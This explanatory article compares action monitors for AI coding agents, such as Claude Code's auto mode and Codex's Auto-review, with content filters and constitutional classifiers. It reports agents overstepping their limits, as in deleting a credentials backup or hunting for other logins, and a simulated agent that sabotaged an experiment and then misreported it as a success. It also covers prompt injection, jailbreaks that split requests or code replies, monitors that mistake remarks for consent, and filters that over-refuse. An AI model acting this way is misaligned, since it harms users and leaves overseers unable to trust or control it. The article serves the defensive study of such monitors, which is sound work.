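# Monitors that look for faults in AI agents' actions, and how they differ from content filters

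## Agents, their faults and the ways a check can err

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, such as by running commands on a computer, editing files, sending messages or moving money. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, both ship their coding agents with a monitor, a separate check that examines what the agent is about to do and can stop it. An action monitor assesses whether a particular step should go ahead, given what the user asked for and what the step will do. This differs from a content filter, an older safeguard that checks whether a piece of text falls into a forbidden category, such as instructions for making a weapon.

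### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that drives Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model sends it a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. To read a project's introductory file, for example, the model calls the tool `shell` with the command `cat README.md` and the folder to run it in. The software runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model, which can then use the file's contents. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a message, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

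The model only writes text, and ordinary software carries out the actions. A check can therefore intervene after the model writes a request for an action and before the software carries it out. The loop also produces a transcript, the ordered record of messages, tool calls and results, which a check can read then or later. Because tool results go into the same prompt as the user's words, the model can follow text from a web page or file that the agent opens as if the user had written it.

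### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the action monitor in the company's coding agent, lists four causes of dangerous actions: overeager help, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a model pursuing its own goal.

An overeager agent works towards the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve of. For example, one of Anthropic's agents hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines overeagerness precisely enough to test. An action is overeager if the user's prompt does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as a folder of access keys. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user asks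 for a casual tidy-up of a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and the only backup of some production credentials. Three of the four agents tested deleted the backup.

The word "implicitly" matters because Claude Code took overeager actions only when it had to infer what it was allowed to touch. It took none when the prompt stated those limits, but when Qu and colleagues removed that statement and changed nothing else, the rate rose to 17.1%. Users rarely write such limits down.

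"Overeager" may also make the behaviour sound more innocent than it is. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to further a user's goals. It also reported that analysis of the model's internal workings indicated awareness, at the time, that the actions were transgressive.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it has the facts wrong, such as when it treats a shared resource as a test copy or a colleague's work as its own. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* probably describes such a mistake. A junction is a folder that points to another folder, so deleting files through it can empty the other folder by accident.

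In a prompt injection, an outsider plants an instruction in material the agent will read. Anthropic gives the example of a file containing an instruction to post the project's secret keys to a web address for "validation". An agent that follows the instruction sends the keys to the attacker.

The remaining case is a model with a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in its account of Claude Code that it did not currently see this in practice, and the clearest cases come from simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a fictional AI laboratory as a research agent whose objections to an experiment had been dismissed by the project lead. The agent replaced a file the experiment needed with one full of zeros, so that the experiment changed nothing, and then reported success. It took covert action of this kind in 11 of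 20 runs of the simulation. Ten of the other eleven models never did so in a combined 200 runs. The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few models, including Gemini, so these counts don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

Real incidents are harder to sort. Anthropic assessed four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests and found no goals beyond the assigned task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes something closer to a separate goal. During internal security tests in July 2026, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and pursued things that might be useful to a wider group of agents. It is debatable whether an aim picked up from other agents is the model's own, but no user had set it.

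### A command with nothing wrong in it

Programmers keep a project's code in branches, parallel versions in which someone can try out a change without disturbing the rest. Some branches exist only on one programmer's machine, and others sit on a server that the whole team shares. In a case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, put together a pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Such a command might read:

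`git push origin --delete login-fix search-v2`

Here `origin` is the usual name for the shared server, and the last two words are branch names. The command is routine housekeeping and contains no objectionable words, so a filter that looked for forbidden topics would not flag it.

If the user had said "delete login-fix and search-v2 from the server", the same command would have been right. A check that reads only the command must give both cases the same verdict, so it will get one of them wrong. Whether the command is a fault depends on what the user authorised. Anthropic's monitor is meant to block the deletion in the original case because the request was vague, the deletion is destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

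The command alone doesn't show why the agent issued it either. The agent could have been overeager, mistaken a colleague's branches for its own, followed a line hidden in a project file, or had some reason of its own to get rid of the work. The cause hardly matters when deciding whether to allow the command, since Anthropic's answer is to block it in every case. It matters more when choosing a remedy because, as Lynch and colleagues point out, a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and goes ahead.

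### Counting the errors

A monitor can raise a false alarm by flagging or blocking a sound action, or miss a fault by letting a faulty action through. Many monitors score how suspicious each action looks and flag any that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also raises more false alarms.

Take 10,000 actions, of which 100 are faulty. The counts are invented, for the sake of the arithmetic.

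| | Faulty actions | Sound actions | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Let through | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The missed-fault rate is the share of faulty actions that the monitor doesn't flag, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound actions that it flags, 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. The base rate, the share of all checked actions that are faulty, is 1%. Precision, the share of flags that point to a real fault, is 80 out of 278, or about 29%. Most of the flags are wrong despite the low false-alarm rate because sound actions outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1.

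Writing b for the base rate, m for the missed-fault rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

If only one action in a thousand is faulty and the monitor is unchanged, precision drops to about 4%, meaning that about 25 of every 26 flags are false.

Faults should be rare in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a Claude model to classify 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Most of these actions, such as sending an email to a customer, were presumably fine, so irreversible faults must be rarer still. Test sets can have much higher rates. *SNARE* (2026), which generates scenarios likely to draw out overeager behaviour, recorded it on 19.51% of its tasks. But even a test designed to elicit faults can find mostly sound behaviour. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic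 settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued real coding sessions into situations where an agent might overstep, for example by using a colleague's login after its own had failed. About seven in ten runs got the lowest possible score for overreach.

Precision measured on a test set full of faults will therefore not carry over to everyday traffic. The false-alarm and missed-fault rates can carry over if the sound and faulty actions in the test resemble the real ones, which is a big assumption.

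Both of those rates are measured at a single threshold. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of faults caught against the share of sound actions flagged at every threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty action scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, counting a tie as half. Suppose three faulty actions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four sound ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The faulty action scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Scoring at random would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

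On the same seven scores, a monitor that flags everything above 0.65 raises no false alarms but misses one fault, while one that flags everything above 0.35 catches all three faults but raises one false alarm. The AUC is 0.92 in both cases. A monitor with a good AUC may still work poorly in practice, because the AUC ignores the base rate and gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use, since they would stop half of an agent's work.

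All of these figures depend on someone knowing which actions were faulty, which in the branch case means knowing what the user intended. Anthropic built its test set of real overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, which yielded only 52. Qu and colleagues labelled 50 of their runs a second time and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, on a scale where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is decent agreement, but it suggests that some of the errors a test attributes to a monitor are really disagreements about how far the user's permission extended.

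### Blocking an action or reporting it afterwards

The simplest way to block a bad action is to ask a person first. Claude Code did this by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began to make its automatic monitor, auto mode, the default for most subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the requests they saw. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how people who must approve one prompt after another while doing their own work stop paying close attention to what they approve.

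An automatic monitor can take the person's place between the request and its execution. When Claude Code's monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and a reason as the result of its tool call, and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the user. In the branch case, the branches would still exist, and the user might only have to answer a question. But the monitor must decide quickly from what has happened so far, and each false alarm delays sound work.

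Other checks read the transcript afterwards. This gives them more time, and they can consider what a command actually did, or a series of steps that looked harmless one by one. They can also cover very large archives. After the break-ins during its security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those in a second pass and found the four incidents already known and no others as severe. One of the four dated from January 2026, and Anthropic had identified it only after going back through further transcripts in August. A check that runs this late can't stop an agent from deleting a branch, and the branch can't be recovered unless somebody kept a copy.

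Discovering a fault late is still useful, because it can lead to repairs and better checks. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, contains 44 cases of agents acting clearly against a user's intention. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But the catalogue can include only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, so it cannot show how many went unnoticed.

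When a Claude Code agent hands part of a job to a second agent, the monitor reviews the second agent's whole record of actions once that agent has finished. If something looks wrong, the monitor attaches a warning to the results before the first agent uses them, but it does not undo what the second agent did.

A content filter checks text, while an action monitor checks actions, and either can run before or after the event. Either can also assess a case neutrally or look specifically for faults, as monitors called critics do.

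## How a content filter judges a text

A content filter is a function that takes a text and a fixed list of forbidden categories and returns a verdict. Most current filters score the text and compare the score with a threshold. Write x for the text, C for the list of categories, s(x, c) for the score of the text in category c, and t for the threshold. Then:

verdict(x) = unsafe if s(x, c) ≥ t for at least one c in C, and safe otherwise

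The text can be a user's request, a model's reply, or both joined together. The formula has no term for who wrote the text, what that person may do, or what will happen when somebody acts on it. These facts can affect the verdict only if the text mentions them, and the filter cannot check whether they are true. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) makes a similar point about guard models, a widely used type of filter, which it describes as treating safety "as a property of text in isolation".

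### From written rules to a trained filter

Developers start by writing down what the filter should catch. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the documentation for a downloadable guard model, lists 14 categories, including violent crimes, defamation, hate and "indiscriminate weapons" such as nerve gas. Anthropic instead writes what it calls a constitution, a set of rules in plain language. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one used against chemical weapons. It lists forbidden topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. The permitted list helps keep the filter from refusing everything related to a forbidden topic.

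The next step is to collect and label examples. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 1.19 million examples for its guard model, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Some came in pairs with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the filter would not learn to treat "make" as a danger sign. Chatbots with safety training rarely write dangerous replies, so the team collected such replies from models without that training. Sharma and colleagues generated their examples from the constitution, then translated and reworded them, and wrapped some in known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

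Training adjusts a language model until its verdicts match the labels. Given a question about how to make a bomb, Llama Guard 4 writes the word "unsafe" and the code for indiscriminate weapons. The output filter that Sharma and colleagues trained estimates, after every token (a word or part of a word), the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate crosses the threshold, the reply stops mid-sentence. The chatbot can therefore show its answer as it writes, without waiting for a check of the whole text.

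Someone also has to choose the threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many settings and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. Anthropic has since deliberately made its thresholds stricter. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the filter blocks even though they are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

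Developers can filter a model's input, its output, or both. An input filter can stop a dangerous request before the model starts to answer. An output filter acts only if the reply itself is unsafe, so the model can still handle a bad request well, for example by declining it. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering prevented more violations than output filtering but also caused more refusals.

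### What guard models catch

On Meta's own English test set, Llama Guard 4 flagged 69% of unsafe replies and 11% of safe ones. Across seven other languages, the averages were 43% and 3%. An 11% false-alarm rate would be hard to tolerate in a product where nearly every reply is safe, although the test replies may be more borderline than ordinary ones.

The Qwen team compared guard models by their F1 score, which combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of unsafe texts that the filter flags:

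F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On seven English sets of prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model averaged 90.0 out of 100 and Llama Guard 4 averaged 75.9. On replies, the averages were 83.9 and 67.5. Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", for cases where reasonable policies differ. The comparison favours Qwen3Guard because the Qwen team counted this verdict as unsafe on some test sets and as safe on others, whichever gave the better score.

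On Aegis, a test set with strict labels, the largest model had an F1 score of 91.4 when controversial texts counted as unsafe and 76.0 when they counted as safe. On the more permissive ToxicChat, the scores were 68.9 and 82.8. Within each test set, only the treatment of controversial texts changed. A poor F1 score can therefore mean that the filter's developers and the test's developers disagree about what to forbid. Meta leaves competing filters out of its own results because they follow different policies.

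A content filter's "safe" verdict also doesn't measure whether a reply is useful, so a chatbot that refuses every request can have all its replies rated safe. The Qwen team trained a small chatbot using the filter's safety rating as the only reward. On test prompts that were mostly harmful, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate was 5.3%, and a separate guard model still rated 98.1% of the replies safe.

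### Constitutional classifiers

Sharma and colleagues tested two main systems, and each produced some of the paper's best-known results. They built the first, a prototype, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on the vast majority of questions in a field. Universal jailbreaks worried them most because a novice building a weapon needs many correct answers and can't tell which are wrong. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody submitted a jailbreak that drew answers to all ten test questions at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product.

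The second system covered chemical weapons only and used a smaller model, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. These figures are much better for a product than the prototype's, but the jailbreak rates come from automated attacks on ten questions, not from thousands of hours of human attempts like those the prototype withstood. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses, found one universal jailbreak for this first generation.

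The older design judged the request and the reply separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could get past it by scattering a harmful request through harmless material, or by having the model answer in coded language that made sense only beside the request. Their replacement judges the request and the reply together. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute, so they added a first check that needs less compute.

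In the final version, that cheaper check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes. With ψ for those numbers at a given token, w for a list of learned weights, b for a learned constant, and σ for a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w · ψ + b)

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized Google model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate filter. In training, they averaged the probe's raw values over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not cause a whole reply to be flagged. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate filter checks the exchange and the system combines the two results. A false alarm from the probe alone therefore uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal. In a month-long trial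 on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the separate filter, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%.

The next table compares the four designs. A serious weakness here means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the oldest | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
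|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter for both sides | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and clear. Testers found 8 weaknesses in the three newer designs in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, but that is too few to rank the designs against one another. Anthropic presents the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, yet the older design's rate was already only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for this comparison. Most of the drop must therefore have come from something other than the new architecture, such as different thresholds or training data.

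Filters of this kind allowed Anthropic to release Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a filter fires, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Even allowing for the many exchanges in a session, that is far more often than 0.05% of exchanges, because these filters cover broader categories and have a wide safety margin.

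The biology filter at first blocked almost everything in its field. Anthropic then rewrote the filter's constitution to allow more harmless uses, made new training data from it and retrained the filter (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

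### Why filters suit harms contained in the text

Working instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asked for them. The model has done its part of the harm once it outputs them, and a content filter can recognise them from the text alone. A developer can therefore set one standard for every user and test it against a fixed collection of attacks. The filter doesn't need to know the user's purpose, which helps because people with bad purposes lie about them. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous biology look like ordinary research, and a filter that gives no weight to stated credentials is harder to bypass in this way.

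A content filter must also rarely flag harmless text. It has to examine everything, and dangerous requests are so rare that false flags can far outnumber true ones, as they can for action monitors. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that a filter for nuclear-weapons conversations, which Anthropic developed with US government experts, was 96% accurate in testing. If, for illustration, it wrongly flagged 4% of harmless conversations and one conversation in 100,000 was harmful, it would raise about 4,000 false flags for each harmful conversation. The newer constitutional classifiers have far lower refusal rates, which makes it practical to screen all traffic.

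A single standard disadvantages people with good reasons to ask. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people from, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. A filter that blocks the dangerous version of such work will often also block the useful version.

Even some standard categories depend on facts outside the text. A statement is defamatory under Meta's definition only if it is false, and Meta acknowledges that judging defamation, copyright and election claims may require up-to-date knowledge. Qwen3Guard's policy forbids "unauthorized" sharing of personal information, but a list of names and addresses looks the same whether or not the people on it consented to sharing it.

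Agents' actions raise this difficulty much more often. Llama Guard 4 has a category for abusing tools that run code, which covers attacks such as breaking out of a restricted environment, but deleting a team's branches fits none of its 14 categories. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) points out that Llama Guard's verdict on a command to erase an entire disk depends on the words around it, when the important fact is that nobody can undo the command. Poor results on agents are therefore unsurprising. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3Guard caught only 1.7% of unsafe tool calls in one set of agent transcripts.

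### A harmful goal split into harmless requests

Suppose someone divides a dangerous project into twenty questions, each of which a student might ask. The filter labels each question "safe", and each label is correct by the filter's definition. Some of the people who attacked the prototype tried this approach. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the filter would then flag students' questions too.

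The filter doesn't have the other nineteen questions or the plan that connects them. A filter that reads a whole conversation can recover some of this information if all the questions appear there, but not if they are spread across conversations, accounts, or companies.

Sharma and colleagues give a reason to think that an imperfect filter can still obstruct a long project. They assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. They present this only as an illustration, and it applies to steps that the filter recognises as dangerous. An attacker who could break the project into innocent questions would get nearly every answer.

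Detecting an attack spread over many requests requires a record of those requests. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and models of similar ability for 30 days, partly for this purpose. The search for such attacks happens outside the filter, after the model has answered.

### A security researcher who quotes dangerous text

A content filter can apply its categories correctly and still block work that protects people. For example, if a researcher pastes malware into a chat and asks what it does, the filter may flag the text because it contains forbidden material. The surrounding words can help, since a request to explain the program differs from a request to improve it. Anthropic lists taking malware apart among the benign uses that Fable 5's filters should allow, but its help pages warn that its filters may interrupt malware analysis. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered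 Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked this way, applying for an exemption and receiving approval a few days later.

Other security work is harder to judge because legitimate and malicious requests can have identical wording. A tester with a client's permission and a criminal without it may both ask for code that exploits the same flaw. Anthropic says the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The tester could add that information to the request, but the criminal could falsely claim the same authorization.

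Anthropic therefore checks identity outside the filter. Since October 2026, its Cyber Verification Program has offered verified security professionals three levels of access with fewer interruptions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the company's most capable model for cybersecurity and the life sciences as available only to vetted organisations. Verification confirms that a user is a security professional, but not that a computer's owner has agreed to let them break into it.

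## How an action monitor judges what an agent is about to do

An action monitor works out what each proposed action will do and whether the user authorised that. To predict what the action will do, it needs facts about where the action will run, such as whether other people use the same server. To check authorisation, it needs a record of what the user said.

An action that nobody asked for may be harmless, as when an agent lists a folder's contents. The monitor should stop any action that could do real harm the user hasn't authorised.

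Anthropic released Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026, and OpenAI added a monitor called Auto-review to Codex in April. The approach has since spread beyond programming. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check that runs before the company's personal agents act.

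### Which actions auto mode reviews

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Actions in the first tier run without review. They include actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and actions the user has approved in advance by writing a rule. But a rule that permits every command beginning with `python` permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data. Auto mode suspends such broad rules while it is on, since the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the monitor. Anthropic found in June 2026 that about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving shell commands, and many of those rules were this broad. Narrow rules, such as one for running a project's tests, stay in force.

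The second tier is edits to files in the project folder. These also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control, which records changes to a project.

Everything else falls into the third tier: shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, changes to files elsewhere and the creation of further agents. A Claude model reviews these actions before they run. According to *Permission modes*, Anthropic's documentation for the current version, the model receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple look-ups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or, in general, tool results.

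### Working out what an action will do

Auto mode instructs the reviewing model to judge an action by its real effect, not its wording. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the model has to assess the program, so the agent can't disguise a deletion by putting it in a script with a harmless name. If the agent joins several commands in one line, the model assesses the whole line as a single action.

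A command's text doesn't always show what the command will do. For example, `rm -rf "$OLD"` deletes whatever folder the variable `OLD` refers to. If the conversation doesn't contain the variable's value, auto mode blocks the command, and the agent can submit it again with the folder's name written out.

Other facts have to come from the computer. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code runs `git status`, which lists those changes, and passes the result to the monitor. It also checks whether a push, which uploads code to a server, would go to a public, private or trusted destination. Anthropic gave the monitor more of this context after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past it.

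The same upload can be routine or a leak, depending on where it goes. Auto mode draws a trust boundary between the user's own systems and the outside world. By default, only the project folder and the servers linked to it at the start of the session are inside the boundary. A server that the agent links later stays outside, so the agent can't make a destination trusted just by linking it.

A company can extend the boundary by describing its servers, storage and internal websites in ordinary sentences. Auto mode ignores these descriptions if they are in the settings files inside a project's folder. Otherwise, as Anthropic points out, someone could publish a project whose settings loosened the rules for anyone who downloaded it. Trusting a destination only allows the agent to send data there, not to delete data stored there.

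In one case at Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. The problem was where the agent was sending the report, which would be a fault even if the report contained nothing forbidden.

### Rules, exceptions and permission

Auto mode began with more than twenty block rules, which Anthropic divides into four groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on things the agent has no reason to trust (such as a stranger's code), and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. A shorter list of exceptions allows harmless actions that match a rule, such as installing software packages the project already lists. Both lists change over time. In March, a rule blocked pushing code directly to a project's main branch. An exception now allows this, though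 the monitor still checks what the push contains.

Block rules come in two strengths. Write H if the action matches a hard rule, S if it matches a soft rule, E if an exception applies, and U if the user explicitly asked for this exact action. Then:

block = H or (S and not E and not U)

An exception or the user's explicit request can override a soft rule, but not a hard one. The built-in hard rule prohibits sending private data outside the trust boundary. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

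U is the hardest of these four terms to judge. Suppose the agent is about to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server. "Force-push this branch" authorises this, but "clean up the repo" doesn't, and neither does "you can force-push", because it names no branch. Approval normally covers one action, so the next force-push needs its own. Details that the agent fills in don't count as the user's choices. In one case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared group of computers. Auto mode is meant to block the cancellation, since the job might belong to somebody else.

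Users can also restrict an agent in conversation. If a user says "don't push", the monitor blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. If the user says "wait until I review before deploying", the agent can't lift the restriction by deciding that the review has taken place. The monitor finds these restrictions by rereading the conversation at each check, so a restriction can be lost if Claude Code drops the message containing it when condensing a long conversation to save space.

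Delegation makes authorisation harder to trace. When an agent hands part of its job to a second agent, its instruction appears where the user's message would normally be. If the first agent asked the second to delete forty branches, a monitor with only the second agent's transcript would find a clear order to do so. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the second agent starts, when it can still compare the task with the user's words. It then applies the ordinary rules to each of the second agent's actions and reviews that agent's whole record at the end.

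### A reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

Codex relies first on a sandbox, which controls which files an agent's commands can change and whether they can reach the network. The user sets these limits, as Bolin notes in *Inside the Codex sandbox* (2026). By default, the agent can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it can't use the network. It must submit a request to do anything more.

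Before Auto-review, the user had to either answer each request to exceed the agent's limits or turn the limits off. Auto-review sends these requests to a second agent instead. The limits don't change, so OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain why OpenAI separated the reviewer from the main agent. OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a particular request should go ahead. Separating the roles also lets OpenAI test and improve the reviewer's decisions independently.

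The reviewer gets more evidence than auto mode's monitor. It receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, the relevant tool calls with their results, and the exact request, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, but it rarely does. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the four risk levels in the published policy. Low-risk and medium-risk requests can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk requests also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer always denies critical ones.

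In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, users would have had to answer 720 requests instead of 3.

This greatly reduces interruptions, but the snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions contained faults or whether all seven denials were right. The proportions also depend on how restrictive the user makes the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. Auto mode suspends rules like this, while OpenAI's documentation recommends writing narrower ones.

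### The branch deletion in both systems

Suppose the agent asked to "clean up old branches" proposes the earlier command to delete `login-fix` and `search-v2`. In Claude Code, this is a shell command that changes something, so it goes to the monitor unless the user has written a rule approving it. The command begins with `git push`, and auto mode allows ordinary pushes, so a check of the wording alone might let it through. But this command removes two branches from a shared server. The server is inside the trust boundary, but that doesn't make the deletion acceptable. A soft rule covers destroying things that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name, and no exception applies. The user mentioned neither the server nor the two branches, so U is false and the monitor should block the command. U would be true if the user had explicitly asked to delete those two branches from the server.

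In Codex, the command needs the network, so under the default settings the agent has to request permission. The reviewer can read the list of branches that the agent fetched earlier. It could also check whether the main branch already contains the work on those branches, in which case deleting them would lose little. This would help it judge the harm but not what the user meant. Deleting a team's branches would probably count as high risk, and a vague request to clean up is weak authorisation, so the reviewer should deny the command. The agent could then show the user the list and ask which branches to delete.

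### Why a monitor mistakes a remark for consent

The monitor doesn't always follow this reasoning. When Anthropic examined the overeager actions that auto mode had let through in testing, it found that in most of them the monitor had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push, but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to the code), and the monitor took this as permission to force-push. Sometimes it treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one.

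The test set was small, so this pattern is based on only a few misses. Incomplete instructions seem unlikely to explain them, because the monitor's instructions already described "clean up my branches" as too vague to authorise a mass deletion. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

Authorisation is harder to judge than danger, partly because there is less to check it against. A force-push overwrites history whoever runs it, so a developer can put it on a list of dangerous commands, and software can inspect the branch beforehand. But whether "clean up the PR" included a force-push depends on what the user meant. The user may not have considered the possibility, in which case rereading the request won't give an answer. The evidence may also be spread across a long session in which the user approved one thing, forbade another and changed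 the plan.

The action alone is little help in judging whether an agent has overstepped, because an overeager agent usually does something relevant to the request. For example, a force-push can tidy up a PR. The monitor has to decide whether the user permitted the action or whether it only serves the user's goal, and the conversation may support either reading.

Anthropic also tried a version of the monitor that saw only the agent's tool calls, not the user's messages. It missed fewer faults than any other version, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested, because it couldn't tell from the tool calls alone what they had permitted.

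Models can judge actions less accurately when they have to account for a user's preferences, even clearly stated ones. Chen and colleagues gave models a proposed action and asked whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. They then added a note about the user's preferences that changed the right answer. For instance, a model should normally execute a routine change, but it should ask first if the user wants to confirm every such change. Claude Opus 4.7 chose correctly in 72.5% of cases without the note and 56.5% with it. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 52.2%.

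Chen and colleagues trained a much smaller model on notes of this kind, and its accuracy dropped only from 88.4% to 87.0%, so models can learn to take a user's wishes into account. But the notes stated those wishes plainly. Real conversations contain many contradictory and outdated preferences, and adding such preferences in a separate test lowered the trained model's accuracy from 87% to 81%.

### Allow, block or ask

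Auto mode and Auto-review either allow an action or block it and give a reason. Neither normally refers uncertain cases to the user, although a blocked agent may stop and ask the user what to do.

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested monitors that judge the actions of desktop computer agents as "allowed", "unrelated" or "unsafe". An unrelated action doesn't help with the task but creates no serious risk. This verdict lets a monitor send an agent back to its task without treating every detour as dangerous.

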